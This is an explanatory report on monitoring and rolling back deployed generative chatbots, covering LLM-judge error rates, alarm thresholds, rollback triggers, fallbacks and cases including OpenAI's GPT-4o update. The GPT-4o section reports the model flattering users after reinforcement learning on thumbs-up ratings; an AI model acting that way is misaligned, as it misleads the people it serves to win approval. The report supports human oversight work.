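*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the judge's catch rate and false-flag rate from a human-labelled sample. But when errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes in the false-flag rate. If the operator believes this rate is 2% and it is really 2.1%, the formula gives an error rate of 0.21% when the true rate is 0.1%. Labelling mistakes make this worse because they carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

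The judge is more useful for choosing which replies people read. Reviewers can read 104 flagged replies in about three and a half hours. They would find about 22 serious errors on a bad day and four or five on a normal one, a difference that is easy to see.

Monitoring with an automatic judge works only for errors that the judge can recognize and report. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the judge had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the judge had not marked any of the conversations as failed.

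The judge flagged many of the problems, producing 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations. But its form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and cart contents went under brand voice. The check that could block a release didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Many of the missed faults also depended on several messages, as when a customer mentioned a dairy allergy after ordering drinks with milk.

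Software generated the test conversations and included an unusual number of difficult cases, so a judge might miss fewer errors in ordinary use. The more general risk is that alerts don't reach a person. An operator can test for this by planting a few known serious errors in the logs each week and checking whether someone receives an alert.

### A worked alarm

Suppose the operators of the service with 5,000 replies a day tolerate a serious-error rate of 0.1%, or five a day, and must act if the rate reaches 0.5%, or 25 a day. They need to decide how many serious errors in the daily sample of 400 should set off an alarm.

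The expected number in the sample, λ, is 400 × 0.001 = 0.4 at the tolerated rate and 400 × 0.005 = 2 at the higher one. When errors are rare and independent, the chance of finding three or more is approximately

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The chance of finding three or more serious errors in a day is 0.8% when λ, the expected number found per day, is 0.4, and 32% when λ is 2. An alarm set at three errors would sound falsely on about three days a year at the lower rate. At the higher rate, it would take an average of 1/0.32, or about 3.1 days, to sound, and the service would send users about 77 serious errors in that time.

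The operator can make each check more reliable by combining data from several days. Each limit in this table gives a false alarm in about 0.8% of periods. The times assume that the error rate rises at the start of a period.

| Period | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a 0.5% rate in one period | Average time to catch it | Serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 errors | 3 a year | 32% | 3.1 days | 77 |
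| 3 days | 5 errors | 1 a year | 71% | 4.2 days | 105 |
| 7 days | 8 errors | 1 every 2 to 3 years | 97% | 7.2 days | 181 |

Weekly totals almost never miss the higher rate, but more users receive serious errors because the operator waits for the week to end. The operator can avoid most of this delay by adding up the errors from the latest three days every evening. With an alarm at five errors, this rolling total also takes about three days on average to detect the higher rate and gives about two false alarms a year instead of three.

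Pooling helps most when a system gets slightly worse. If the error rate doubles to 0.2%, the weekly alarm takes about five weeks on average to catch it. A daily alarm set at four errors would raise about as few false alarms but take almost four months. It therefore makes sense to run a daily alarm for sudden failures and a weekly one for gradual decline.

Reviewing more replies also shortens the wait. If experts read 800 replies a day and the alarm sounds at four errors, they detect the 0.5% error rate after 1.8 days on average, by which time users have received about 44 serious errors. The experts' combined reading time rises from about 13 hours a day to about 27.

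These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the daily alarm set at three errors takes more than 12 days on average to go off, and about 311 serious errors reach users by then. Reviewers could plausibly miss that many. When two people independently marked 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and both found defects in eight of the same conversations. Zhang and colleagues judged that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed.

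### What should trigger a rollback

An error rate is only one reason to withdraw a system. The operator should write down three kinds of trigger before launch:

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A single severe event | A reply helps someone plan suicide | Stop generated replies on that subject at once, or on every subject if the cause is unclear |
| A rate above the limit | Reviewers find three serious errors in one day's sample | Return to the old system that day, then read more replies |
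| An unapproved change or a loss of monitoring | The supplier switches models, or reviewers get no logs for a day | Return to the old system until staff have rerun the tests or restored the reviews |

A "severe event" has to be worse than an ordinary serious error. Even if serious errors occur only at the tolerated rate of 0.1%, reviewers will find at least one on about a third of days, so a service that withdrew its model after each one would hardly ever run it. The written definition should name specific outcomes, such as an injury or a reply that encourages self-harm.

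An unapproved change should lead to a rollback even without evidence of harm, because the operator's tests no longer apply to the system that users are getting. The operator should also roll back if monitoring stops, because if nobody is reading the replies, the operator can't tell a day with 25 serious errors from a day with none.

After an alarm about the error rate, reviewers can check whether the alarm was false by reading more replies from the same days. Another 1,000 replies should contain about five serious errors if the rate is 0.5%, and about one if it is 0.1%. Reading them takes about 33 hours of work, so the old system should be running in the meantime.

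Any reviewer on duty should be able to switch back to the old system without asking permission, including at night. A false alarm leaves users on the old system for some hours, while a day spent looking for a manager exposes them to 25 serious errors. Restarting the generative system is less urgent, so it should require approval from the person who signed off the launch, after they have seen the cause of the rollback and the new test results. The operator also needs its own switch, because otherwise the reviewer has to ask the supplier to turn the model off and wait for them to do it.

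### When narrowing the service is enough

The operator can sometimes keep the model running but stop it from answering questions on one subject. This is reasonable if staff know what caused the problem, the cause affects only that subject, and tests show that the software reliably recognizes messages about that subject. If the parents' helpline found that its model gave bad advice about weaning, it could send the old approved replies on weaning and let the model keep answering questions about sleep.

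Limiting the system to fewer subjects isn't enough after an unannounced model update, because the new model can fail on any subject. Blocking one bad answer, as Tessa's supplier did in early 2023, isn't enough either. The Government Digital Service has ruled out fixing individual answers in GOV.UK Chat because it says a service covering so much guidance needs improvements that work for every question.

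Narrowing a chatbot's scope can also delay a decision the operator should make about whether to roll it back. New York City narrowed the scope of its MyCity chatbot and, by January 2026, made visitors accept its limitations before they could use it, according to The Markup. These measures probably prevented some harm, but the city kept paying for the chatbot.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

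In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Both the company and reporters have described the decision to release it, so the case shows especially clearly how good metrics can outweigh experts' doubts, although the update did not replace a scripted system.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting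 sycophancy.

The new version, which staff called HH, did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test. In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

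Before a release, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off and, according to three employees, opened a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges only that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, and says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. By both accounts, OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users in the trial liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

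OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

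OpenAI handled the withdrawal better than the launch. It had an earlier version ready, and it used the new instructions as a stopgap while preparing to remove the model. But OpenAI was lucky that the fault annoyed vocal users, because a fault that pleased everyone would have produced good ratings and few complaints.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B results look good. It still counts how often people return. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) described return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo that October set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Return visits can be a sign of usefulness, but users also returned more often to the model version HH.

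An operator with experts on its staff could give them a limited veto over launches. If they test a new version and say that something feels wrong, the operator delays the launch while they write, say, 50 conversations that should expose the problem and compare the old and new versions on them. For OpenAI, this might have taken a few days, about as long as it took to release and withdraw the update.

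### How long withdrawals take

| System | First known warning | Withdrawal | Time from first warning | Time from public criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before launch | About April 29, 2025 | More than five days | About four days |
| Tessa | Complaint in October 2022 | May 30, 2023 | About seven months | Under a day |
| MyCity | Article of March 29, 2024 | By February 4, 2026 | About 22 months | About 22 months |

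The MyCity article's date comes from THE CITY (2024), which reported the story with The Markup. The time for Tessa runs from when the charity NEDA received screenshots of the public test.

The response to Tessa's failures could look quick or negligent, depending on when one starts counting, because two earlier warnings had led only to corrected text. A rule requiring a full review whenever a user received dieting advice would have applied in October 2022, whether the advice came from a script or a generative model.

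MyCity shows that publicity isn't a reliable trigger for a rollback either. The evidence against the chatbot was at least as public as the evidence against Tessa, but the mayor defended it and promised improvements. Without a written limit on serious errors, the city could treat each improved answer as a reason to wait for the next. It already marked answers every week, so setting a limit would have taken almost no extra work.

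### Keeping the old system usable

A rollback is possible only if the operator still has something to go back to. It can lose that in several ways:

- **It has dismissed the staff.** NEDA removed Tessa only days before its human helpline was due to close. By June 2023, Michigan Public reports, it was offering a screening tool, a map of resources and plans for new programs instead.
- **It has deleted the script or stopped updating it.** A benefits script that is a year old may give last year's rates, so restoring it would replace one set of wrong answers with another.
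- **Its contract has expired.** The script may run only on the former supplier's platform, and a new contract could take months.
- **The supplier has retired the earlier model.** In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, according to Fortune (2026). That is about six weeks' notice at most, half of what the parents' helpline would need to test a replacement. Companies that reach a model through their own software may get different terms.

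People can rarely take over all of an automated system's work at short notice. If the parents' helpline turned off its chatbot altogether, its nurses could face ten times as many conversations as they expect the chatbot to pass on. The script therefore has to remain the main fallback, with the nurses free for urgent cases.

The best way to keep a script in working order is to use it. The service with 5,000 daily replies could permanently use the script for 5% of them, or 250 a day. Staff would soon notice a broken link or an outdated rate, and the operator could continuously compare the two systems. If the script is clearly worse, this is unfair to the users who get it, and the operator can instead run it only for testers and switch everyone to it for an hour each month as a drill. At least one drill should happen at night.

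Staff can be a flexible fallback if they are still employed and have the right equipment. In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to its national phone line. It could do this because it had been moving its field offices onto the same phone platform as the national line. The agency's Office of Inspector General reports that the line's average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The reassigned employees couldn't serve visitors to their own offices on the same days, and the auditors didn't check whether service there suffered.

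An operator cannot maintain two full systems forever. It could retire the scripted system once a simpler fallback, such as a page of essential advice and a staffed phone line, has handled a full drill on a busy day.

### Supplier outages

An outage forces a rollback without anyone deciding on one. On September 3, 2026, three major AI services had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a routing error, Anthropic had an infrastructure fault, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing center. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, notes that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once.

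A second AI supplier can serve as a backup, but the two suppliers may share data centers or network equipment, so one failure could take down both. If each is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would be down together only 0.01% of the time, or a little under an hour a year. A single three-hour failure that affected both would last more than three times that long. Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the September outages, but SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", so at least some other companies relied on its Memphis center.

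A backup model also needs its own tests. If the software automatically switches to another supplier's model during an outage, users get a system that nobody has checked with the operator's prompt, documents and guardrails. Unless that model has passed the same tests as the first, a stored reply with a phone number is safer. Somebody then has to answer the phone. ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) makes this point, but it is a press release from a company that sells phone services and so has a commercial interest in making it.

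A script on the operator's own computers would keep working through such an outage. The hybrid system, in which a model chooses among approved replies, would stop working unless the operator had kept the old menus as another way to reach those replies.

### When the old system is worse

OpenAI's rollback restored a late-March version that staff called GG. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't show how many were using GG or whether an earlier version would have prevented any of the crises.

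A rollback can remove a visible failure and restore one that people have stopped noticing. The operator can work out in advance whether it would help by comparing how often each system harms users. Suppose the generative system now makes 25 serious errors a day, including missed emergencies. Suppose also that 50 messages a day concern emergencies, and that missing them is the script's only serious fault. A rollback would cut serious errors to 10 a day if the script misses 20% of those messages, but raise them to 30 if it misses 60%.

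These totals count every serious error equally, which may be wrong. Missing a heart attack is worse than giving a wrong dose of a mild painkiller, so clinicians should compare the kinds of error as well as the numbers. The operator also needs to know the script's miss rate before the alarm sounds, and can get it from the shadow run or from the 5% of traffic that the script still handles.

If the script is worse than the model overall, the operator can use the script's approved replies only for the subjects where the model is failing. It can also turn both systems off and direct people to staff or official pages, as New York eventually did with MyCity. Canada's tax agency would have a harder choice if its generative chatbot began to fail, because its old scripted chatbot, Charlie, was less accurate in the agency's own tests. Going back to Charlie could give more people wrong answers unless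 the new chatbot had become much worse.

An unapproved change makes it harder to compare the generative system with the old script, because the operator doesn't yet know how the altered system behaves. A weak script with a measured error rate may still be the better choice for the few days that testing takes. But if the script is known to miss most emergencies, it would be safer to send people to a phone line or a page of essential advice.
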